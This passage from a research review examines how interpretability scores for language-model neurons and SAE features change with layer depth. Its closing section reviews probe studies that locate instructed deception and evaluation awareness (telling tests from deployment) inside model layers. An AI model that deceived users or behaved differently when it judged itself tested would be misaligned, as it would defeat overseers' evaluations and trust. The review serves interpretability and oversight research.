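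*FADE* used four scores on four layers of Gemma 2 2B, whose layer numbers run from 0 to 25. The layer comparison covers MLP neurons and not SAE features, which the FADE team tested only in layer 20. Three of its scores are input scores. For clarity, a language model writes text to fit the description, and the score measures how reliably this text activates the neuron more than random text does. In terms of the AUC, it is |2 × AUC − 1|, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 1. Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural text that a language model has rated for the presence of the concept. Purity measures whether the strongest activations belong to the described concept alone. The fourth, faithfulness, is an output score. With R₀ for the share of continuations that contain the concept when the neuron is switched off, and R for the highest share that any change to the neuron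 produces,

faithfulness = (R − R₀) ÷ (1 − R₀)

or 0 if no change raises the share. A score of 1 would mean that the researcher can make the concept appear in every continuation.

*SAEExplainer* covers five depths of Gemma 2 9B. A language model takes each feature's direction as input and writes a description of the feature. The researchers first trained this model on existing descriptions. They then had it propose several descriptions for each feature, generated text from each description, and trained the model to prefer descriptions whose text activated the feature strongly.

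The newest figures are from *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which mainly proposes a new kind of SAE that draws on whichever layer matters most for the prediction at each token. For comparison, Zeng, Fu and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. They give no explanation score for each layer, but they do report the number of "interpretable" features, meaning those whose activation exceeds 15 in at least four contexts, and the rise in the model's prediction error when SAE reconstructions replace its activations.

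| Source | Model | Unit | Metric | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau Lab on OpenAI's work | GPT-2 XL | MLP neurons | Correlation of predicted and true activations (input) | Falls with depth |
| Bau Lab on Singh and colleagues | BERT | Dictionary features | Response to text written from the description (input) | Worse in later layers |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | SAE features | Detection and fuzzing (input) | Lowest in the first few layers, then level |
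| *FADE* | Gemma 2 2B | MLP neurons | Clarity (input) | 0.60, 0.44, 0.67 and 0.59 in layers 3, 12, 20 and 25 |
| *FADE* | Gemma 2 2B | MLP neurons | Faithfulness (output) | 0.009, 0.016, 0.011 and 0.025 in the same layers |
| *SAEExplainer* | Gemma 2 9B | SAE features | Input score | Peak at 30% depth, dip at 50%, then above 80% at 70% and 90% depth |
| *SAEExplainer* | Gemma 2 9B | SAE features | Output score | Peak at 30% depth, lowest at 90% |
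| Zeng and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | SAE features | Number of strongly active features | Nearly level, between 2,675 and 3,135 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | SAE reconstructions | Rise in prediction error | Smallest in layer 3 (0.070), largest in the last layer (0.389) |

Only the two oldest results show a simple decline in input scores. In the newer ones, scores are lowest at the start or in the middle of the model. The dip in the middle is better supported, because it appears in two models, for both neurons and SAE features, and with unrelated methods. In Gemma 2 2B, clarity, responsiveness and purity are all lowest in layer 12, where responsiveness is 0.54 and purity is 0.43. FADE also reports a manual check of 50 randomly chosen neurons in that layer, many of which respond to several unrelated things.

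The finding that layer 20 did best in that study is less certain, because the FADE team had tuned its method for writing descriptions on that layer, which may have given it an advantage. But the tuning can't explain why layer 12 did worse than layers 3 and 25.

Paulo and colleagues and the SAEExplainer team both studied SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, but only the SAEExplainer team found a dip in explanation scores at 50% depth. The features were similar in the two studies, so the difference probably comes from how each group wrote and scored its descriptions. It could also be chance, since there are only five depths to compare.

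The language model that writes the descriptions can affect scores as much as the layer does. When the FADE team used different models to describe the same kind of SAE features in layer 20, average clarity rose from 0.39 with Llama 3.2 1B to 0.61 with GPT-4o. That difference of 0.22 is close to the gap of 0.23 between the worst and best layers in the table. *SAEExplainer* gives an example from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, about three-quarters of the way through the model. An existing description of one feature mentioned "coding syntax" and web development, and text written to fit it didn't activate the feature at all. A new description named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and text written to fit it activated the feature more strongly than any of the stored examples. The feature was concrete, so a low score would have reflected a careless description and made the layer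 look harder to explain than it is.

Studies also disagree about the effect of dictionary size. Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more features get higher scores, but in the FADE team's tests, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the dictionary grew from about 16,000 features to 65,000. The FADE team suspects that larger dictionaries split concepts so finely that the explainer can't describe the differences between them. Any comparison of layers would at least have to use dictionaries of the same size.

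The output scores show no consistent pattern across the two models. In Gemma 2 2B, faithfulness is highest in the last layer, as one would expect if late features have the most direct effects. But all four values are so close to zero that the ranking means little. Even in the last layer, changing a neuron raised the share of continuations with the concept by an average of only 2.5% of the maximum possible increase. For SAE features in layer 20, the figure was about 17%. In Gemma 2 9B, output scores are lowest at 90% depth, where they were expected to be high.

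SAEExplainer's training may be partly responsible for that. The reward was the feature's activation, so the model learned to name what triggers a feature and was not rewarded for describing the feature's effects. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the first round of this training raised the input score by about 20 points and the output score by only 5. The effects of late features may be hard to describe, or this explainer may describe triggers even where effects would be easier to describe. Testing an explainer that has seen what each feature does to the output could settle which is true. FADE tested something similar in layer 20 by describing SAE features from the tokens they make more likely. Faithfulness rose from 0.21 to 0.29, while clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

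Zeng and colleagues' count of features is weak evidence on interpretability, despite its name, because no one checks whether the descriptions fit. It shows that an SAE finds about as many strongly active features in a late layer as in an early one. The rise in prediction error is more informative. An increase of 0.070 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token drops by about 7% on average (geometric mean). In the last layer, the drop is about 32%. So even if the last layer's features have good descriptions, they leave out more of what the model needs to predict the next token than the features of any earlier layer. Explanation scores cannot measure this loss because they only cover the features that an SAE has found.

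Zeng and colleagues also sorted 100 features from their new SAE by type and recorded which of layers 3 to 11 they came from. About 75% of the selections for features that cover a concept across different words came from layers 3 to 5, as did about 76% of those for features that track a contextual pattern such as comparison. Features for punctuation, numbers and similar details were spread over all the layers, with the largest share, 40%, from layers 9 to 11. These results show that fairly abstract features can come from early layers and very plain ones from late layers, but Zeng and colleagues warn against inferring from them where a model represents abstract things. Their method picks the layer to which the next prediction is most sensitive, which may not be the layer where a concept is clearest.

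### How reliable is a high score?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, directly checked the best of OpenAI's explanations, sampling 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

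On average, only 64% of the words that should have activated a neuron according to its explanation did so. The explanation covered 50% of the words that did activate the neuron. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday". Among these 300 neurons, the OpenAI score had a slightly negative correlation (−0.1) with results on the new test.

Huang and colleagues show with a small calculation how an explanation can be half wrong and still get a perfect score. Imagine a neuron that activates on "2000" and nothing else, with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The OpenAI score uses ten excerpts, of which five activate the neuron most and five are random. The mistake comes to light only if "2001" turns up in one of the random ones. If a share p of all excerpts contains it, the chance of this is

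1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

When p is 0.1%, the wrong explanation goes undetected 99.5% of the time. The score is good at detecting explanations that miss the neuron's strongest triggers but very poor at detecting ones that are too broad. This matters for comparing layers if broad explanations are more common in some layers than in others. Nobody has measured whether they are, but it is plausible, because an explainer that fails to find the exact trigger of a complicated feature is likely to name a general topic instead.

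Paulo and colleagues address part of the problem by testing descriptions on excerpts from every tenth of a feature's activation range and on excerpts that don't activate it. They found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples were specific but failed on weaker activations. Similarly, people who could predict an image unit's peak response did badly on less extreme images. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more but could be too broad.

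The second part of Huang and colleagues' audit tested whether the explained neurons affect the model's answers. A model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers made such swaps on tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing the neurons whose explanations matched the concept and had the highest scores. On most tasks, swapping these neurons had about as much effect as swapping the same number of random ones. Swapping neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words had far more effect. Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's answer on any task.

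Depth did affect the causal results. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept best accounted for about 80% of the whole layer's causal effect. In the middle and late layers, the researchers saw effects only when they swapped neurons across several consecutive layers at once. Tracing causes neuron by neuron is therefore easier in the early layers of GPT-2 XL. The result is also a reason not to work neuron by neuron in later layers, and Huang and colleagues doubt that single neurons are the right thing to explain at all.

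They also fitted linear probes to groups of neurons. The F1 score, which balances the two kinds of error (1 is perfect), rose from 0.56 for a single neuron without a probe to 0.73 for a probe on the 16 neurons with the most similar explanations. But a probe on 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. Information about a concept is evidently spread widely over a layer, and a probe can detect it from neurons whose explanations are unrelated to the concept.

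### The same scores without any learning

A more basic check is to run the procedure on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, and in another they randomised those too. A third version was the model before training. They trained SAEs at regular intervals through each model, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

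In the largest of these models, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped from layer to layer. A control that gave each token a new random vector at each occurrence scored close to chance, which shows that the scoring was working. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and this gap narrowed as the models grew. The result for the smallest models agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores can distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

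A random network has learned nothing, but it still processes the same token in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find features that activate on one particular word, which are very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has the sparse structure that SAEs look for, and that random layers preserve it or even strengthen it. They tested both ideas on toy networks but did not determine which one explains the result.

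They did find a difference between the trained and random models in how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens, which they measured using entropy. A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, so later features depended less on particular words. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise.

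Paulo and colleagues used the same kind of score, so the level stretch in their results does not by itself show that a late layer's abstract features are as well understood as an early layer's simple ones. A random network with features for single words could score high at every layer. However, the later features of the trained Pythia models were less tied to single words, and their descriptions still scored about as well as those of the simpler features in the random versions. This is some evidence that abstract features can still be described, though it is not strong, since a description can name the right tokens, miss the context and still do well on fuzzing.

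A fall in the scores is just as ambiguous. It could mean that late features are harder to understand, or that there are fewer single-word features to raise the average. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run their scores on a randomised copy of the model and also measure how abstract the features are. None of the SAE studies in the table reports a randomised baseline for each layer, so it is unclear how much of each curve comes from what the model learned at that depth.

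## Why features deep in a network can be harder to describe

A deep feature might be hard to put into words for at least five reasons, which predict different patterns in how explanation scores change with depth. If every layer adds some difficulty, scores should fall steadily from input to output. If the cause is abstraction, scores should dip in the middle of a language model, since its last layers have to get back to concrete tokens. If the cause is the preparation of the output, scores should fall only near the end. In most of the newer results for language models, scores are lowest at the start or in the middle, which counts against steadily increasing difficulty and output preparation more than against abstraction.

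### Composition and long context

An early neuron depends on very little. In the Pythia models, where a layer's attention and MLP blocks run side by side, the first MLP block has access only to the current token. A later neuron responds to a combination of earlier results, which are themselves combinations of results from before them. Ferrando and colleagues describe how information can either pass through a block or skip it along the residual stream, so two blocks give four routes from input to output, and each further block doubles the number. With two blocks per layer, there are 2⁸ = 256 routes by the end of layer 4, and 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, by the end of layer 40. A researcher therefore can't define a late feature by working through everything that feeds into it, although many of the routes may carry almost nothing.

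A late feature may also depend on text a long way back. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that early layers give more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers do. Explainers usually work from short excerpts, such as the 32 tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, so they may not see the words that activate a late feature.

Lad and colleagues also deleted and swapped whole layers. Based on all these results, they propose that language models work in four stages. In detokenization, the first layers join pieces of text into words and names. In feature engineering, the model builds increasingly abstract features but makes little progress towards predicting the next token. In prediction ensembling, which starts about halfway through the network, the model turns those features into candidates for the next token. In residual sharpening,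 the last layers remove what is no longer needed. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and the measurements average over many tokens, so any particular token may be processed differently.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that detokenization, the assembly of word pieces into a whole word, occurs in the first 6–30% of layers in twelve models. The paper traces the start of the process to layer 1, where a few attention heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of the word, and the MLP block combines the two. A single direction in an early layer predicted whether the model would eventually assemble the word, with an AUC of 0.94 for isolated sequences and 0.97 in natural text.

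In Llama-3.2-3b, which has 28 layers, simple classifiers can tell from the activations for "An apple" whether the object is edible, and they do best in layers 2 to 7. The best layers are 8 to 12 for relations between two items, such as how closely people think they are related, and 10 to 15 for analogies between four items ("Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken"). These results show a steady rise in abstraction with depth. But when about 100 words of filler follow the items, classifiers can still recover the same properties from the last word of the filler, only in deeper layers. Some of what the deep layers hold is therefore a compressed record of concrete things mentioned much earlier, and a 32-token excerpt is too short to show what a feature of this kind stands for.

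In Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct, which has 80 layers, information about relations and analogies peaks twice, in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33. Qwen-2.5-72b shows the same double peak, but DeepSeek-V2.5, which has a different design, does not. Between the peaks, information about text buried behind filler rises, so the model may be bringing in wider context before processing the relation again. Both peaks come in the first 41% of the network, so researchers are more likely to find relational features there than in the last layers.

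If difficulty grew with the number of routes, composition would predict a steady decline in explanation scores. The stages suggest a dip instead, because features stop getting more abstract once the model starts to convert them into tokens. Image networks give a reason not to rely too much on composition alone, since a feature can be built in a complicated way and still match a simple word, such as "horse". The late units in these networks are the most composed, yet people found AlexNet's fifth layer the easiest to describe.

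### Accumulation in the residual stream

Because each layer adds two vectors to the residual stream, the stream after layer L is a sum of the original embedding and 2L contributions:

x(L) = x(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(L) + MLP(L)]

That makes 9 vectors after layer 4 and 81 after layer 40. If each attention head is counted separately, the totals in a model with 16 heads per layer would be 69 and 681. The stream has the same number of dimensions throughout, so describing a feature in layer 40 requires separating it from many more contributions than in layer 4.

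The argument for a steady decline counts every vector as equally important. But Lad and colleagues found that the MLP outputs grow with depth and are largest in the final layers of all 11 models they measured, so a late contribution can outweigh many early ones. They also found that deleting a layer, or swapping it with its neighbour, left 72–95% of the model's prediction accuracy intact. The first layer was an exception, and deleting it was catastrophic. Much of what the middle layers add must be redundant, and the last layers may erase features that earlier ones wrote.

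Elhage and colleagues' calculation about a 50-layer model has the same starting point but leads to a different curve. They count the neurons that read from the stream as well as those that have written to it, so the stream is most crowded in the middle of the model.

When Zeng and colleagues replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, the prediction error was largest in the last layer. This measurement fits accumulation best, but it has another possible explanation. Later layers may repair an error made in layer 3, but no layer follows the last one to repair its errors. The explanation scores show no such trend in the newer studies.

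### Turning towards the output

A late feature may be hard to describe because the researcher is describing the inputs that activate it rather than its effect on the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a feature that is active on sentences about business and financial competition. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. The two observations are consistent because the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

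The usual way to see what a late activation is leading to is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The lens takes W, the matrix that turns a transformer's final vector into next-token scores, and applies it to the vector h from an earlier layer, after the usual rescaling (LayerNorm):

logit lens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W

The result shows which token the model would predict if it skipped all the remaining layers. In GPT-2 XL, nostalgebraist found that very early layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland", while later layers gave reasonable guesses, which then improved. After "model with 175", for instance, an intermediate guess was "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma. The actual next word was "billion". nostalgebraist warns that the activations probably hold other information that scores over tokens can't reveal.

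Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens is unreliable before the late layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token. It also consistently favoured some tokens over others. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's real ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

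The trouble is partly one of format. The matrix W fits the last layer, and earlier layers represent the same information along different directions. Skipping the remaining layers also leaves out whatever they add on average. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A · h + b)

They trained A and b to match the lens's predictions as closely as possible to the model's final ones, leaving the model unchanged. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth and was much less biased. A lens trained on one layer also worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss, so the format changes gradually with depth.

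*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) objects that the logit lens is correlational, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information the lens finds. Belrose and colleagues tested this for the tuned lens by removing the directions that most affected the lens's predictions. These directions tended to have unusually large effects on the model's own output too.

Both lenses make late layers look easier to understand than early ones, which is the opposite of the usual claim. The tuned lens narrows the gap, so earlier layers seem obscure partly because of the tool used to read them. But its predictions still improve with depth, because the model hasn't finished computing the next token at earlier layers. A lens trained on next-token predictions is also poorly suited to finding a concept that the model represents but isn't about to output.

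Lad and colleagues used the same matrix W to look for neurons that promote particular tokens. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by W, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token in the vocabulary. A "prediction neuron" has almost no effect on most tokens and strongly raises a few, while a "suppression neuron" strongly lowers a few. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the models and were most common at about 85% depth. In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumbered them.

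These neurons work in groups. When Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "-ing", probes on several prediction neurons were more accurate than a probe on any single one, and sometimes more accurate than the model itself. A correct description of one late neuron may therefore be of little help in predicting what the model will write. This could be one reason FADE's output scores for single neurons were so close to zero.

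In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the turn towards the output in 100 SAE features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They applied the logit lens to each feature's direction and listed the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear in that list. The output score measures how much strongly amplifying the feature raises the probability of the list's highest-ranked token.

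Input scores were generally high in the first half of both models and close to zero in the last third, where output scores rose. Features in between had low scores on both. One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82, because it activated on "primary" and the lens also gave "primary". Amplifying it had no useful effect, and eventually the model broke down and repeated "school". A feature in layer 22 whose top lens token was "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluently about a girl's messy hair.

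The fall in input scores is compatible with the high scores that *SAEExplainer* reports for late features, because the two measure different things. Arad and colleagues test whether a feature activates on the same tokens that it promotes. A feature that is active just before a mention of hair would fail that test, but a person or language model could still describe its triggers well. For the same reason, the low scores in the middle layers show only that individual tokens are bad descriptions of the features there.

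Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested full-sentence descriptions of features. They amplified a feature while the model wrote text, then asked a language model to use the description to tell that text apart from two sets written with other features amplified. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, the language model chose correctly 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on activating examples and 56.5% with descriptions based on logit-lens tokens. Guessing would give 33.3%. The lens-based descriptions did worst on early layers and improved with depth. Combining both kinds of evidence improved results on tests of what triggers a feature as well as tests of its effects.

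They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the lens gave a more general version of the same concept. The other 13% had no clear connection. Looking only at the input therefore limits a description, but it can often still produce a useful one.

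If this were the main reason for low scores, input scores would fall and output scores would rise in the second half of a model, but SAEExplainer did not find this pattern.

### What a dictionary leaves out

An SAE can only provide features that its training text and objective lead it to learn. Sharkey and colleagues report that replacing the activations of GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions reduced the model's performance by 10% if the SAE was trained on text for the task, and by 40% if it was trained on general text. An SAE may also contain features that never activate on the text used to describe them. These "dead" features make up as much as 29% of some SAEs for Gemma-2. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of them and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP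 layers. For most of the features that activated, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

The pressure to use few features at a time causes other distortions. A larger dictionary may split a "cats" feature into separate features for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. Or a feature for words beginning with "e" may fail to activate on "elephant", because the elephant feature already implies the first letter and training favors using one feature over two. "Words beginning with e" would then be a good description with an exception that nobody could guess. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a limit that more training can't remove. If two features always occur together in the data, an SAE can't reliably separate them without further assumptions, so its dictionary is only one of several that would fit the data.

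These problems would get worse with depth if late features depended on rarer combinations of circumstances, which is plausible but unproven. A problem more closely tied to depth is that features can be spread over several layers. If layers 10, 11 and 12 each add part of a feature, an SAE on layer 10 captures only a fragment of it. Once complete, the feature may stay in the residual stream for another 20 layers, and an SAE trained on each of those layers will learn its own version.

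A crosscoder replaces these separate dictionaries with one. It takes in activations from several layers, computes a single set of feature activities, and reconstructs all the layers from it:

x(l) ≈ b(l) + f₁d₁(l) + f₂d₂(l) + … for every layer l

A feature has the same activity f in every layer, so a researcher can describe it once. Its direction d can differ from layer to layer, which allows for the drift that Belrose and colleagues found. The length of d(l) indicates how strongly the feature is present in layer l, so the researcher can also see where it begins and ends.

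A cross-layer transcoder is designed to imitate the computation of the MLP blocks. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

MLP output(l) ≈ b(l) + contributions from the features of layers 1 to l

If a model strengthens the same feature in ten successive layers, the transcoder can represent this as one feature with ten outputs, which makes the chain from cause to effect much shorter. But the model itself may reach the same outputs in a different way from the transcoder. Sharkey and colleagues warn that it isn't straightforward to turn features spread over several layers into a causal account of the model's mechanisms.

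A crosscoder feature has no single layer, so it has no obvious place on a curve of explanation scores by layer. For ordinary SAEs, the spreading of features across layers should lower scores most in the middle layers, where a feature has many layers on either side that may hold parts of it. But spreading can't fully explain the dip there, because the FADE team also found a dip in Gemma 2 2B's neurons, which don't come from a dictionary.

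### Concepts without human words

People may also lack words for what a model represents. The best-known statement of this idea, which is about image classifiers and AI in general, is in Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Hubinger was describing Olah's views as he understood them, and Olah replied in the comments that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views".

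In Hubinger's account, very simple models such as linear regression are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah's example was InceptionV1, which is more interpretable than AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until about human-level performance, after which concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. He explained in a comment that he meant abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more effort to understand. Hubinger suspected that models become harder to interpret at this stage only because of the limits of a human overseer, and that an overseer with AI assistance might not have this difficulty.

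The horizontal axis of this curve is the strength of the whole model, and the post makes no claim about layers. Applying the curve to depth would require assuming that going from early to late layers is like going from weak to strong models. The evidence for the original claim is also thin. In a review a year or so later, Daniel Filan argued that image classifiers may only appear to have humanlike concepts, since nobody had worked out how the networks construct them. He added that an easily understood concept can still be hard to recover from the wiring, as neuroscientists know from studying people. The scores for 835 image networks have since supported Olah's high opinion of InceptionV1 but not the trend, because more accurate networks tended to score lower.

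Even a weak model can learn a strange method. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to use a Fourier transform for modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) gives better evidence of where in a language model concepts are hard to name. Oskin trained a transformer whose units have to act as clear detectors, with activations close to 0 or 1. Most units in its feed-forward (MLP) blocks responded selectively, but only about half produced an output that corresponded to a category of words. The abstract concepts had no such name, and the model carried them through its middle layers and turned them into recognisable tokens only at the end. Features tied to a token usually occupied a single unit, whereas abstract concepts were spread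 over many units, and over more of them in deeper layers. Oskin thinks that ordinary transformers plausibly share this structure, but the result comes from a model built to be legible. The study also treated a concept as unnamed when no tokens matched it, and a sentence might have described it better.

### Which explanations fit the curves

The two oldest curves, from GPT-2 XL and BERT, match what composition and accumulation would produce if difficulty built up layer by layer. In the newer curves, scores stay level or recover after the middle layers, which couldn't happen if difficulty only increased with depth. Accumulation is therefore the weakest of the five as a general explanation. Late features do shift towards the output, which explains why some of them have poor input descriptions, but input scores don't consistently collapse in the last third of a model.

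Of the five explanations, abstraction and the lack of suitable words best fit a dip in scores in the middle layers. A language model's early features stay close to its input tokens, and its late features come close to the tokens it is about to produce. In between, features need not correspond to a word. The same idea accounts for most of the curve in image networks, where the output is a named object and scores rise through most of the later layers. It doesn't account for the drop in the last tenth of those networks, or for Paulo and colleagues' finding that SAE features were worst described in the first few layers of Gemma 2 9B. None of the five explanations predicts Paulo and colleagues' result, and Arad and colleagues found features with high input scores as early as layers 0 and 1 of the Gemma-2 models.

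The evidence for the dip comes from only a handful of layers in two related models, and nobody has yet varied one of these causes while holding the others fixed. Rescoring the same features with much longer excerpts would be a fairly direct test. If the dip shrank, missing context would be a large part of the problem. If it stayed, a lack of words for the features would become a more likely explanation.

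## At which layers deception, goals and evaluation awareness can be read

A dip in explanation scores matters to an auditor only if the concepts the auditor is looking for are found at that depth. So far, researchers have read deception and one planted goal most clearly between about 30% and 50% of the way through a language model. They have found evaluation awareness at almost every depth, from the first layer to the last, but much of that spread seems to come from how they measure it.

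### Deception on instruction

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave two chat models factual statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked them to answer "True" or "False". One prompt told the model to be honest, one was neutral, and one told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. The models usually obeyed. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 97% under the honest prompt to 10% under the deceptive one.

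The researchers took the activations at the last token before the answer and used SAEs to split them into features at every layer. They then averaged the features for each prompt. With t for the truthful average and d for the deceptive one, they compared the two in three ways:

distance = ‖d − t‖
cosine similarity = (d · t) ÷ (‖d‖ ‖t‖)
overlap = features active in both ÷ features active in either

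In Llama, similarity and overlap fell sharply between layers 10 and 16 while the distance rose. All three measures were most extreme at layer 16 of 32, or 50% depth. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the peak came at layer 21 of 42, also 50%. The cosine similarity between the truthful and neutral averages stayed above 0.95 throughout.

This shift may reflect the instruction rather than deception. The deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", and a model has to process any unusual instruction before it can follow it. Long and colleagues did not include a prompt that asks for wrong answers for an innocent reason, such as a game in which "True" and "False" swap meanings. Without that comparison, the peak at 50% could be the depth at which the instruction has its largest effect.

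Their linear probes have a similar limitation, since they predicted which answer the model would give, not whether the answer was deceptive. The probes did best near layer 14 in Llama (44% of the way through the network) and layer 21 in Gemma (50%). On harder material, including statements joined by "and" or "or", the probes did best two layers deeper in Llama.

The difference between honest and deceptive prompts persisted past the network's midpoint. In Llama's last layer, one feature was strongly active under the deceptive prompt and almost inactive under the truthful one, so an investigator who looked only at that layer could still have found the difference.

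Some recent work on deception combines several layers instead of choosing one. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reads activations from six layers spaced evenly between 30% and 90% depth. The paper's simplest detector trains one probe per layer, drops the probes that fit their training data badly, and averages the rest. Its most elaborate detector is a small transformer that attends across layers as well as tokens. Combining layers is a sensible precaution if different kinds of lie are readable at different depths, but the combined score doesn't show which depths those are.

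### Evaluation awareness, from the first layer to the last

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, probed all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. At each layer they computed a direction from contrasting prompts:

v = average activation in testing contexts − average activation in deployment contexts

To score a new prompt, they projected every token's activation onto v and averaged the results. They built directions from several sets of contrasting prompts and tested them on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark that includes questions about whether a text comes from a test or from real use. The four best probes came from layers 23 and 24, at about 30% depth, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.83. Another set of prompts worked best at layer 71 (89% depth), but its AUC there was only 0.64.

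Two later studies applied this method to many smaller models and got much less consistent results. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that the median best layer across 35 open models was 46% of the way through the network. They write that very few models peak past the midpoint, but by the layer numbers they list, 15 of 36 model variants do. The best layer ranges from layer 1 of 31 in one model to the last layer in two others.

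Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that the peak tended to come at earlier layers in the larger Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models. The Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters peaked at 96% and 97% depth, and those with 14 and 32 billion at 2% and 3%. The two smaller Gemma models peaked at 89% and 98%, and the largest at 30%. The smallest Qwen model, at 33%, does not fit the pattern, and the two Llama 3.2 models both peaked around 40%.

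Manek suggests, with some caution, that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available from the early layers. The result for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model points to a simpler explanation, because the probe works best at 2% depth, with an AUC of 0.75. That model has 48 layers, so 2% depth is layer 1, and Manek takes the activations before each layer's attention block. The residual stream there should therefore hold only the token embeddings. Averaging them summarizes which words the prompt contains, without their order or context, so the probe is probably picking up vocabulary.

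The two studies tested some of the same models. Their results for Llama 3.2 roughly agree if we use the chat versions from Nayan and colleagues. For Gemma 2 9B, Manek reports a peak at 98% depth, while Nayan and colleagues report one at about 10% in both the base and chat versions. Both studies used the same kind of probe and questions from the same benchmark.

The results of Nayan and colleagues suggest why this can happen. They tested Qwen3-14B with its "thinking" mode on and off, which changes the prompt but not the weights. The best layer was 33 of 39 without thinking and 6 of 39 with it, although the AUC hardly changed (0.68 and 0.70). Presumably, the curve of AUC across layers has two peaks of similar height, and a small change in the prompt can change which is higher. Changing the dataset moved the best layer even further. Switching from SAD to prompts that vary format and purpose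 separately moved it from 16 to 47 in the chat version of Gemma 3 12B and from 46 to 2 in the base version.

The result can also depend on which tokens the probe reads. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether a probe could separate questions from an honesty benchmark from messages that real users had sent to a chatbot. In Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B, a probe on the last token of the prompt reached an AUC of about 0.8 in the first few layers but was near chance in later ones. When they averaged over all tokens instead, the probe separated the two groups only weakly in the early layers and had an AUC of about 0.3 in the middle and late layers.

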